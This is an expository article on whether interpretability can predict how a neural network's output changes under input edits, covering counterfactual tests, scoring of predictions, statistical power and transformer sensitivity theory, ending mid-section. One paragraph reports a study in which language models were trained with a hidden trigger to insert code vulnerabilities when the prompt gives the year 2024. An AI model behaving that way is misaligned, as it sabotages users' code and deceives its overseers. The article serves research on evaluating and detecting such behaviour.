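# Can interpretability predict how a neural network's output changes when its input changes?

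## What a claim about input sensitivity says

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are adjusted during training to fit data. It converts an input, such as an image, a medical record or a passage of text, into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and returns an output, such as a class, a price or a probability. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, but they do not write the rules by which it sorts images or completes sentences. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules, or something close to them, from the parameters and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the layers compute between input and output.

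A description of how a network works should let researchers predict, before running it, how its output will change when someone replaces a word, masks a pixel or alters one field of a record. Such a controlled change is an input edit, the altered input is a counterfactual input, and the network is the target model. An input-sensitivity claim is a claim about whether, in which direction or by how much the target model's output changes under a specified set of input edits.

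In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that it is not obvious how to get from complete knowledge of a neural network's parts to predicting what the whole network will do. This is so even though, as they note, neural networks are deterministic functions, and anyone who has the parameters can compute the output for any given input and repeat the experiment exactly. Biologists have no comparable access to the systems they study.

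A claim must also specify which output it is about. On each run, a language model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the surrounding software then picks one. An edit to the input that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the model's output, but a user who sees only the most likely token would see no difference.

### The forms a claim can take

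A toy function with two inputs has enough structure to show the main forms:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − 1) + x1·x2

The first term stays at zero until x1 passes 1 and then rises with x1, much like the output of a common type of artificial neuron. The second term multiplies the inputs, so the effect of each input depends on the other.

| Form of claim | Example for f |
|---|---|
| No effect | With x2 = 0, moving x1 anywhere below 1 leaves the output at 0. |
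| Direction | With x2 at 0 or above, raising x1 never lowers the output. |
| Size | Raising x1 from 0.5 to 2 changes the output by 1 + 1.5·x2. |
| Flip point | If outputs above 0.5 mean "yes", then with x2 = 0 the answer flips as x1 passes 1.5. |
| Bound | For x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, the output stays between −1 and 3. |

Most of these claims are false without their conditions. Even the direction of the effect depends on x2. Increasing x1 from 0.5 to 2 raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 but lowers it by 0.5 when x2 is −1. The forms of claim also differ in how easily they can be wrong. A random guess will often get the direction right but hardly ever the size, while a bound covers infinitely many inputs and a single counterexample disproves it.

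Flip points have their own literature under the name "counterfactual explanations", which give the smallest change in an input that would produce a desired prediction. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes them as the counterpart of ordinary effect estimates, which estimate how a given change in the input would change the output.

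### Slopes and finite changes

The derivative of a function is its slope at a point, the rate at which the output changes for a vanishingly small change in an input. At the point (0.5, 0), the toy function has a slope of zero in x1, because the first term is flat there and the second has slope x2, which is 0. Raising x1 to 2 still changes the output from 0 to 1, so somebody who reads the slope as "the sensitivity to x1" will wrongly predict that this edit does nothing. The slope is correct for small edits to x1, which do nothing at this point, but it carries no information about the bend at x1 = 1, and the edit went past the bend.

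This matters because many interpretability methods use slopes, while many of the questions people ask are about finite edits. Statisticians have the same problem with marginal effects, which some software computes as a derivative and some as a forward difference, f(x + h) − f(x), for a step of size h. Scholbeck and colleagues argue for dropping the derivative. In one of their examples, extending a curve's slope at 0.5 by one unit gives an error almost as large as the true change. The derivative is even less useful for decision trees, because their predictions are constant over whole regions of the input. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, even though a step of ordinary length often changes the prediction.

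The forward difference is exact for any function because we compute it by running the model twice and subtracting one output from the other, so it measures the change that an interpretability result would have to predict. Averaging it over many inputs can cancel effects of opposite sign. In the toy function, the step from 0.5 to 2 gives +1 at x2 = 0 and −1 at x2 = −4/3, so the average over a data set with equal numbers of both would be zero. A long step can also move an input outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on values between −5 and 5, then moved every point up by one. The points that started above 4 ended outside the training range, and their measured effects were erratic. Deleting a word from a sentence may well do something similar to a language model if it leaves a string that nobody would write.

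### What interpretability methods report

Few interpretability methods return a claim in any of the forms above. Somebody has to translate.

Attribution methods give each input feature an attribution score, which is meant to express how much the feature contributes to an output. A saliency map, for example, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive an image classifier's prediction is to each pixel. Other methods measure contributions against a reference input, such as a black image, so their scores depend on which reference is chosen. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats these scores as evidence of which features matter, but not of how the network uses them.

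Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to one and determine how much information it takes from each position it can read. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern.

A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads work together to support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a large branch of circuit research in which researchers count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a data set of examples of the behaviour.

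Researchers test such proposals with internal interventions, which change activations or components inside the network but not the input. They may switch a component off (ablation), replace its activation with one from another run (patching), or shift the activations along a chosen direction (steering).

A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train on the target model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary with more entries than the vector has numbers. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept that a person can name.

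Language models also explain their own answers in words, but these explanations are not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answers. Faithfulness usually means how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, though researchers test it in different ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to judge explanations by how much they help an observer, who sees the model's answer with or without the explanation, predict its answer to a nearby counterfactual input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps must also match.

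### Changing the inside and changing the input

Predicting the effect of an internal intervention is different from predicting the effect of an input edit, although papers sometimes offer the first as evidence for the second. Suppose the toy function computes its two terms in two separate units, and a researcher switches off the first unit at the point (0.5, 0). The output stays at 0 because the unit was already at 0. The unit can therefore seem irrelevant at this point, even though the whole change in the output passes through it when x1 rises to 2.

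*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a case from a real network. Radford and colleagues had trained a network to predict text and found a single neuron in it that tracked sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest later switched that neuron off, and the network could still detect and label sentiment about as well as before, because other parts of it carried the same information. Swapping "wonderful" for "dreadful" in a review, however, would presumably still have changed the label.

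An input edit changes activations along every path at once, whereas an intervention usually changes one path and holds the rest fixed. To predict the effect of an edit from the result of an intervention, a researcher needs to know how the edit changes the component in question and what the rest of the network does at the same time. Interventions remain the better tool for finding out which component carries an effect, but that is a different question from how the output changes when the input is edited.

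### Why not simply run the model?

Anyone who wants to know how a network responds to an edited input can run the network on that input and look at the output. For one edit to one input, no interpretability method will improve on this.

Testing a claim by running the network on every input it covers becomes harder as the claim widens. The small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A ten-token prompt therefore allows about 480,000 edits that replace a single token, and a researcher could run them all. There are about 100 billion edits that replace two tokens, and about 7 × 10^46 ten-token prompts in total. Running a sample of those prompts could refute a bound that covers all of them, but could not establish it.

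Rare inputs are a related difficulty. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that a model's top prediction is a particular token when inputs are drawn at random from a specified distribution. They choose tokens whose true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allow each method 65,536 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under random sampling. Computing the true values for comparison took about four billion runs per model and distribution, for models of only one to four layers. Such small probabilities matter because improbable events eventually become certain when a model is used at very large scale, and adversaries can make them common much sooner, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

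Running the model can still work better than interpretability when the output is rare. The best methods in Wu and Hilton's comparison searched for inputs likely to trigger the token and ran the model on them. Methods that extrapolate from the spread of internal activations came second, ahead of random sampling. Parulekar and Liu object that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected such zeros using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

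Some inputs also go untested because nobody thinks to try them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Changing one digit exposes the behaviour, but a tester would need a reason to change it.

The last difficulty is that an edit may change several things at once. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", although the English sentence gives no gender. The profession may have caused that choice, or masculine may just be the default. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" will not show which, because the swap changes both the profession and everything else the training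 data associate with the word, including gender.

Looking inside the network does not automatically help either. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and a neuron that pushes the translation towards the masculine. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and both readings give the same prediction for every sentence in those data. Their predictions differ only for a new sentence about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not. Running the model on such a sentence is useful again, and comparing the two readings is how we know to choose it.

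### The demand for claims that can fail

The doctor example assumes that an interpretation yields definite predictions about new sentences. Leavitt and Morcos complained in 2020 that much of their field instead built intuitions from striking pictures and seldom said what result would show those intuitions to be mistaken. Saliency maps are one of their two case studies. A saliency method should give a score of zero to a feature that the network ignores, which is an easily checked claim of no effect, and a score above zero to a feature that alone changes the prediction. Many saliency methods fail to meet this pair of requirements. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that resetting all of a network's parameters left the maps from many methods almost unchanged. Such maps cannot hold much information about how the trained network would respond to an edited image.

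Leavitt and Morcos then take a vague hypothesis and improve it in steps. Their very weak version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which no observation could contradict. The weak version predicts only that such neurons exist. The average version predicts that switching them off will lower accuracy. The strong version specifies a feature, such as curves, and predicts that switching off curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos also contrast it with a rival hypothesis, that directions spread across many neurons matter more than single neurons.

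Even the strong version predicts the result of an ablation. A version for input edits might be that if the network relies on curve detectors to recognise bicycles, then straightening the wheel rims in a photograph will lower the score for "bicycle" more than an equally large edit to the frame. This claim specifies the edit, the output and the direction of the change, and it could easily turn out false.

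Lee and colleagues apply the same demand to current methods and extend it. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run and the interpretation holds beyond the data that suggested it. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under counterfactual conditions. Of the three, they treat prediction as the strongest form of evaluation.

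They find none of four common families of methods adequate by this standard. Attention fails all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the data used to find them. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature for refusing requests, identified on chat-formatted text, did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property off the activations, passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to base its decision on concepts that experts named beforehand, are falsifiable but not predictive.

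These grades are a position paper's judgements, not measurements. In the paper's main example of prediction, which is hypothetical, researchers who have never heard of gender bias in translation find profession and gender entangled in a model's activations, and write a test for the bias before anyone has seen it happen. A real case would count only if the researchers made the forecast before running the model, and if the forecast was more accurate than what someone without access to the activations could have guessed from the training data.

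## How a prediction of output change is tested and scored

Suppose a researcher studies a language model's activations and comes to believe that the model gives out drug doses more readily to people who seem to be medical staff. She then predicts that if she adds "I am a nurse" to a question about a drug, more of the model's answers will state a dose. To find out whether studying the activations helped, she has to write the prediction down, make the edit, measure how the answers change, and check whether someone who never saw the activations would have predicted the same thing. A careless choice at any of these steps can make the interpretation seem much better or worse than it is.

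### Writing the claim down first

A testable prediction specifies the prompt, the edit, the feature of the output and the smallest change that counts. For example, it might say that adding "I am a nurse" to a particular prompt raises the share of answers that state a dose by at least 30 percentage points. "The model is sensitive to profession" is too vague to test, because almost any difference between two sets of answers would confirm it. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers, and the prediction has to be about the share of answers that show a behaviour, called the behaviour rate.

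The criterion for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour also has to stay the same throughout. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) write one yes/no question about the behaviour before they edit the prompt. A separate language model then answers that question for every response to every version of the prompt. If researchers could reword the question afterwards, for example from "states a dose" to "discusses dosing", they could usually find a wording under which the rate of the behaviour changed.

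Whoever describes the edit to the predictor should not know how it changed the output, because a description such as "the crucial phrase was removed" gives away the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model describe each edit without seeing its effect.

### Choosing the edits

The researcher should also choose the edits carefully and fix the list in advance, so that she can't later drop the edits where the prediction failed.

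Adding "I am a nurse" changes several things at once, as swapping "doctor" for "nurse" did in the translation example. Besides stating a profession, it makes the prompt longer and may make the question sound more sincere, so she could predict the output correctly for the wrong reason. Adding "I am a baker" to the same prompt instead would help separate the effect of the profession from the other effects. Karvonen and colleagues also found confounded edits in their own experiments, and discarded about 10% of their claims after checking for edits that changed more than one factor. The language model running the experiments had sometimes tested several factors together and sometimes changed something by accident while editing a long transcript.

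Changing only one feature of an input can make the input unrealistic, because real features are often correlated. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied an earlier single-change method to descriptions of patients and employees. One edit produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40, and another produced an executive on an entry-level salary. A model's answer about an impossible patient may reveal little about how it treats possible ones. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, and that a model may still report a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expressed one, presumably because it relies on what it learned in training.

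*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids impossible inputs by taking its counterfactual inputs from the data set itself, pairing records that differ in at most two features. These pairs are as plausible as the data they come from, but many of them change two features at once, which Karvonen and colleagues try to exclude. An edit can change several factors when the test is only whether that edit will change the output, provided that the predictor has information about all of them, but attributing the change to one factor requires an edit that isolates it. Edits to two features can also reveal interactions, such as the x1·x2 term in the toy function, which a test that changes one feature of each record can miss.

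Edits can also be too small. If 95% of the edits on the list leave the output unchanged, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time, and an explanation can barely improve on that. Some tiny edits do change the output, but for no reason anyone can state. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough. Karvonen and colleagues describe a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording of the prompt. They removed many such cases by describing each edit by its intention ("change the athlete to a musician"), having an agent carry it out again from the description, and keeping the roughly 90% of claims that held up. This makes the test fairer to the interpretability method, but it also limits the result to behaviours whose cause can be put into words.

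An edit that changes the input too much tests the predictor's general knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* borrows an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The predictor is then asked whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help, because the predictor also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. The size of the edit also mattered in the paper's less extreme tests, where the benefit of the explanations shrank as the limit on how many features could differ between records rose from one to three to five.

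### Measuring the change

A measured behaviour rate is only an estimate. If p1 and p2 are the rates before and after the edit, and the researcher collects n responses to each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

√( p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n )

With 30 responses per version and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is about 13 percentage points. A shift of 50 points is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A shift of 15 points is just over one standard error, and an edit with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

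Karvonen and colleagues, who use 30 responses, therefore count a claim as true only if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as false only if it moved by 15 or less, and they exclude everything in between. The "false" label is less reliable than the "true" label, because an edit that really moves the rate by 30 points would still measure at 15 or less about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point shift at the usual 5% significance level would require about 170 responses per version. Excluding the middle range also makes the test easier than ordinary use, where many edits have moderate effects.

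Many outputs don't reduce to a yes/no question. For these, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole sets of responses. They test one word of a prompt at a time:

1. They sample a set of responses to the original prompt (40 in their example code), replace the word with a near-synonym, and sample a second set.
2. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings lie close together.
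3. They compute the energy distance, E = 2A − B − C. Here A is the average distance between an original and an edited response, B is the average distance among the original responses, and C is the average distance among the edited ones.
4. They pool the two sets, shuffle them, split them again at random and recompute E, 500 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large as it was for the real split.

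B and C measure the model's ordinary variation. If the edit has no effect, an original response is about as far from an edited one as from another original, so A, B and C are nearly equal and E is close to zero. The shuffles show how large E gets by chance alone. Comparing one original response with one edited response can't separate the effect of the edit from the model's ordinary variation.

Rauba and colleagues repeat the procedure with several near-synonyms for each word and average the p-values. They conclude that the system in their clinical example is stable because none of the five words with the largest effects reached significance at the 5% level. That conclusion is too strong, because a high p-value can also mean that there were too few responses or that the synonyms were too close to the original word. Averaging also hides effects. If one replacement has a p-value of 0.01 and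 four others have 0.5, the average is 0.40, which is not significant even though one replacement was.

Testing many words can produce false alarms by chance. If none of the 200 words in a prompt affects the output, testing each one with uncorrected p-values and a 5% threshold would still produce about ten false alarms. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

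A claim of no effect needs a different test. The researcher decides in advance the largest change that would count as negligible, then has to show that the true change is no larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests to check whether a model's behaviour has shifted. It also compares two samples from the same model, where a sound method should find no difference. Kaplan's earlier method, on which it builds, included positive controls as well, which are cases with a known difference that the method should detect. The same checks apply to input edits. The method should find no difference between two batches of answers to the unedited prompt, and it should detect the effect of an edit that obviously matters.

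### Who else could have guessed it

Many people would guess, without looking at any activations, that a model gives drug doses more readily to a user who is a nurse. A correct prediction supports the interpretation only to the extent that it beats such guesses, so the test needs a comparison predictor who has everything except the interpretability result.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests predictions in two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then makes a second prediction with the explanation added. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use the same design with both people and language models. They contrast it with the work of Chen and colleagues, who measured accuracy only with the explanation and so could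 not tell how much the explanation contributed. With human predictors, the order of the phases could matter, because people may stick to their first answer or may do better just from a second look. A language model can make each prediction without any record of the other.

A weak comparison predictor makes any explanation look useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five language models as predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the target model's answer stayed the same. With one, they did so in 12% to 20%. Some of that improvement might come from anything that makes a predictor predict change less often, such as being told how often the target model's answers change on edits of this kind. The comparison predictor should probably have that figure too. The paper also uses a stricter control, in which the predictor reads an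 explanation by a different model that gave the same answer, to test whether any sensible explanation would help.

Neither predictor may run the network on the edited input, because the test then wouldn't measure anything about the interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors read activations but not change them, because changing an activation inside the network can come close to making the edit itself. This restriction is reasonable, but it rules out steering and patching, so the results don't show what those methods could contribute.

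The rule is harder to enforce when the predictor is a language model. If it is the same model as the target, it can answer the counterfactual question itself and report that answer as its prediction. Four of the five predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) were also targets. The comparison predictor has the same advantage, so the overlap would more likely hide a benefit from the explanations than create one. The control that used explanations from other models excluded predictors from the same family as the target or the explainer.

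### Scores for yes/no claims

Accuracy is the share of claims that the predictor gets right. It depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims, so Karvonen and colleagues make their set half true and half false before applying the last two filters. On a balanced set, a predictor that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the probability above which the predictor accepts a claim as true. Suppose a predictor gives every true claim a probability of 0.4 and every false claim 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects every claim and scores 50% on a balanced set, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures this separation. The curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly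 chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The predictor in this example has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In one of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, a large model was asked to predict whether its answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. It predicted a change in 11% of the cases where the answer did change and in none of the others. Its accuracy on this balanced set was only about 56%, well below what its AUROC would have supported.

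A predictor can have a high AUROC and still give inaccurate probabilities. It is calibrated if the claims to which it gives a probability of 40% turn out true about 40% of the time. The imaginary predictor is badly calibrated, since all of its 40% claims are true. Someone deciding whether an edit is safe to make needs calibrated probabilities, but a good ranking is enough for choosing which edits to test first.

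### Scores for the size of a change

To score predictions of how large a change will be, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and measured changes, but correlation ignores scale. If three edits are predicted to move the rate by 5, 10 and 20 points and actually move it by 20, 40 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each prediction is too small by a factor of four. The average absolute error, here 35 points, shows how far off the predictions are.

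Measurement noise also limits how high a correlation can go. If the true effects of the edits vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 13, even perfect predictions of the true effects would have an expected correlation of only about 0.84 with the measured ones. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore more impressive than it would be if perfect predictions could reach 1.

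### How much the explanation added

Simulatability gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 points. The same 8 points would be a much larger achievement for a predictor who started at 90%, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

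In the example this is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanation removed, on balance, a little over a quarter of the errors. A value of 1 means the predictor made no errors with the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means the predictor made more errors with the explanation than without it.

The formula becomes unstable when the comparison predictor is already very good. A rise from 95% to 97% scores 0.40 and a fall from 95% to 93% scores −0.40, though in a small test either change could easily be due to chance.

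Normalized gain also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is false if the target model answers partly at random. The paper sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-32B and calculated that a predictor that always forecast the model's most common answer would have a normalized gain of 0.78, not 1. In the worked example, if the best achievable accuracy were 90%, the explanation would have supplied 8 of the 20 available points, or 0.40.

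Normalized gain, which divides the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement, still depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 0.34. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 0.23. Gains from studies with different predictors are therefore hard to compare.

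### How many claims a test needs

Small improvements take a lot of claims to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,250 claims with the explanation and another 1,250 without it, if the two sets are different. The figure comes from a standard approximation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

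Using the same claims in both conditions usually requires fewer claims, because a claim that is hard for one predictor tends to be hard for the other, and those differences in difficulty cancel. Only the claims on which the two predictors disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the explanation changes 12% of the answers, correcting 8.5% and making 3.5% wrong. The net rise is again 5 points, but about 375 claims are now enough. The 12% is realistic, because the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested changed between 8% and 16% of their predictor's answers. If the two predictors' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 40% of the claims, and the number of claims needed would return to about 1,250.

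*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation that comes from which questions are in the test from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second kind. On a test of 164 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a 5-point rise would be hard to detect without pairing the results by question.

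These calculations also assume that the claims are independent, which they often aren't. Karvonen and colleagues draw up to four claims from each behaviour they investigate, and a predictor who misunderstands the behaviour may get all four wrong. If results within a group of four have a correlation of 0.2, the researcher needs 1.6 times as many claims, or about 2,000 instead of 1,250. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such groups. Another solution is to resample whole questions when estimating the error, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for paraphrases of the same question.

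The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error were half its true size, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of about one third. In half of those false positives, a useless explanation would appear to help.

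## What the transformer architecture implies about input sensitivity

The design that all transformers share is enough to predict some effects of editing an input, without examining a particular network's activations. A transformer combines information from different tokens by averaging, and an average changes little when only one of its many terms changes. In a language model, early tokens also have more routes to the output than later ones, so a token's influence should depend on its position. Researchers have proved theorems based on both observations and compared some of them with measurements on real networks.

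### How information reaches the output

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token position and updates all of these vectors in every layer. To update one position, an attention head first computes a score a_j for every position j it can read. The score depends on how well a "query" vector from the position being updated matches a "key" vector from position j. The head then converts the scores into weights:

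w_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The head's output is the average of the "value" vectors from all those positions, weighted by w_j.

A residual connection adds the attention output to the vector already at the position, which preserves the old information. A small feed-forward network and layer normalisation also act on each position separately. The network transforms the vector, and layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions.

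Models that generate text use a causal mask, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so an edit to an earlier token can change the prediction only if attention carries its effect to the last position.

### Why one token among many should matter little

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to all n positions it attends to. If an edit changes one value vector from v to v′, the head's output changes by (v′ − v)/n. That is a tenth of the difference between the two vectors in a ten-token prompt, and a ten-thousandth of it in a 10,000-token prompt.

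Unequal attention weights don't remove this limit as long as the scores stay within a fixed range. If every score lies between −B and B, no weight can exceed e^(2B)/n, because the numerator is at most e^B and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(−B). With B = 1, the largest possible weight in a 1,000-token prompt is about 0.007. With B = 5, the formula gives an upper bound of about 22, which is not useful because weights never exceed 1.

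Extra layers don't remove the limit either. After the first layer, the vector at the edited position may have changed a lot, while every other vector has changed by an amount of order 1/n. In the second layer, the last position receives about 1/n of the one large change plus an average of the many small ones, and the sum is still of order 1/n. Each further layer increases only the constant in front of 1/n. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves a bound of this kind for transformers without layer normalisation.

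Real transformers can avoid the limit in two ways. First, a head can give one token a much higher score than the rest. If that score exceeds the others by log n, the token's weight is n/(2n − 1), or about one half, however long the prompt is. Second, layer normalisation can turn a change of order 1/n into a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which is tiny when the entries are nearly equal.

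*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) classifies the 1/n bound as a theory that underpredicts what transformers can do. The bound suggests that a transformer should struggle with FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of a string, but in practice transformers learn it easily.

### Average sensitivity

Theorists usually study these limits on strings of bits, where an input edit flips one bit. The sensitivity of a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. The average sensitivity of a function is the mean of this number over all 2^n strings of length n. Dividing it by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output.

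In a majority vote among three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because one flip can't overturn a unanimous vote. Each of the other six strings has sensitivity 2, because flipping either of the two majority bits reverses the result. The average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5, so half of all single-bit flips change the output.

| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | Share of random flips that change the output, n = 101 |
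|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of 1s is even | n | 100% |
| MAJORITY | Whether 1s outnumber 0s | about 0.8·√n | 8% |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | 1% |

PARITY is the extreme case, because flipping any bit of any string changes its output. The average can also hide large differences between strings. For MAJORITY on 101 bits, 84% of strings have sensitivity 0, while the 16% where the vote is 51 to 50 have sensitivity 51.

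### Sensitive functions are hard to reach by training

Training may not find the parameters a transformer needs to compute a function, even when such parameters exist. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak set the parameters of a transformer with layer normalisation by hand so that it computed PARITY. Training did not find such a solution, and small changes to one of the hand-set parameters sharply increased the error.

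Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable. Let B be the amplification from layer normalisation on a given string, multiplied over all layers, let C be a constant that grows with the size of the network's weights, and let H be the number of attention heads. Then, for a function with average sensitivity s on strings of length n,

C × (average of B²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n

The right-hand side stays small as n grows for FIRST and MAJORITY, but for PARITY, where s equals n, it grows roughly like √n. A network that computes PARITY therefore needs larger weights or stronger amplification as the strings get longer.

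Strong amplification makes the network fragile because it depends on vectors whose entries are almost equal, and a slight change to the parameters destroys that near-equality. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when a tiny random change is added to all the parameters. They show that when the outputs are −1 and 1 and the network is wide relative to its depth, sharpness on very long strings is at least about s/n. For PARITY, this bound is 1, the same as the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the bound shrinks towards zero, so the theorem does not require their solutions to be fragile.

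Solutions for sensitive functions lie in narrow pits in the loss landscape, which is the training error plotted over all possible parameter settings. Gradient descent can easily miss these pits.

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length. For FIRST, MAJORITY and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin excluded training runs that failed to learn the function, so the results describe the learned solutions but not how often training succeeded. Networks sometimes learned PARITY at these lengths, and at 25 bits sharpness jumped as the error fell to zero.

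Another of their experiments is closer to predicting outputs on untested inputs. They generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had each network label all 1,024. The networks' labels had lower average sensitivity than the random functions, and the difference was largest with the smallest training sets. Someone who knew only the architecture could have predicted the direction of this difference.

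The limit applies to answers computed in a single pass. A network that writes down the running parity after each bit needs only the last result and the next bit at each step, so each step has low sensitivity. Networks trained this way had low sharpness even on strings of about 300 bits. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may avoid the limit in the same way. The theorems also cover only transformers without a causal mask, but most language models have one.

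### Long inputs on which no flip matters

Two functions can have the same average sensitivity even if one is slightly sensitive on every string and the other is highly sensitive on only a few. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many strings have each level of sensitivity. They are particularly interested in strings with sensitivity 0, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged.

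Suppose the network must answer with a margin, so that its output score is at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, where ξ is a fixed positive number. Flipping an input bit can then change the answer only if it moves the score by at least 2ξ. If the length of the string guarantees that no flip can move the score that far, the string has sensitivity 0.

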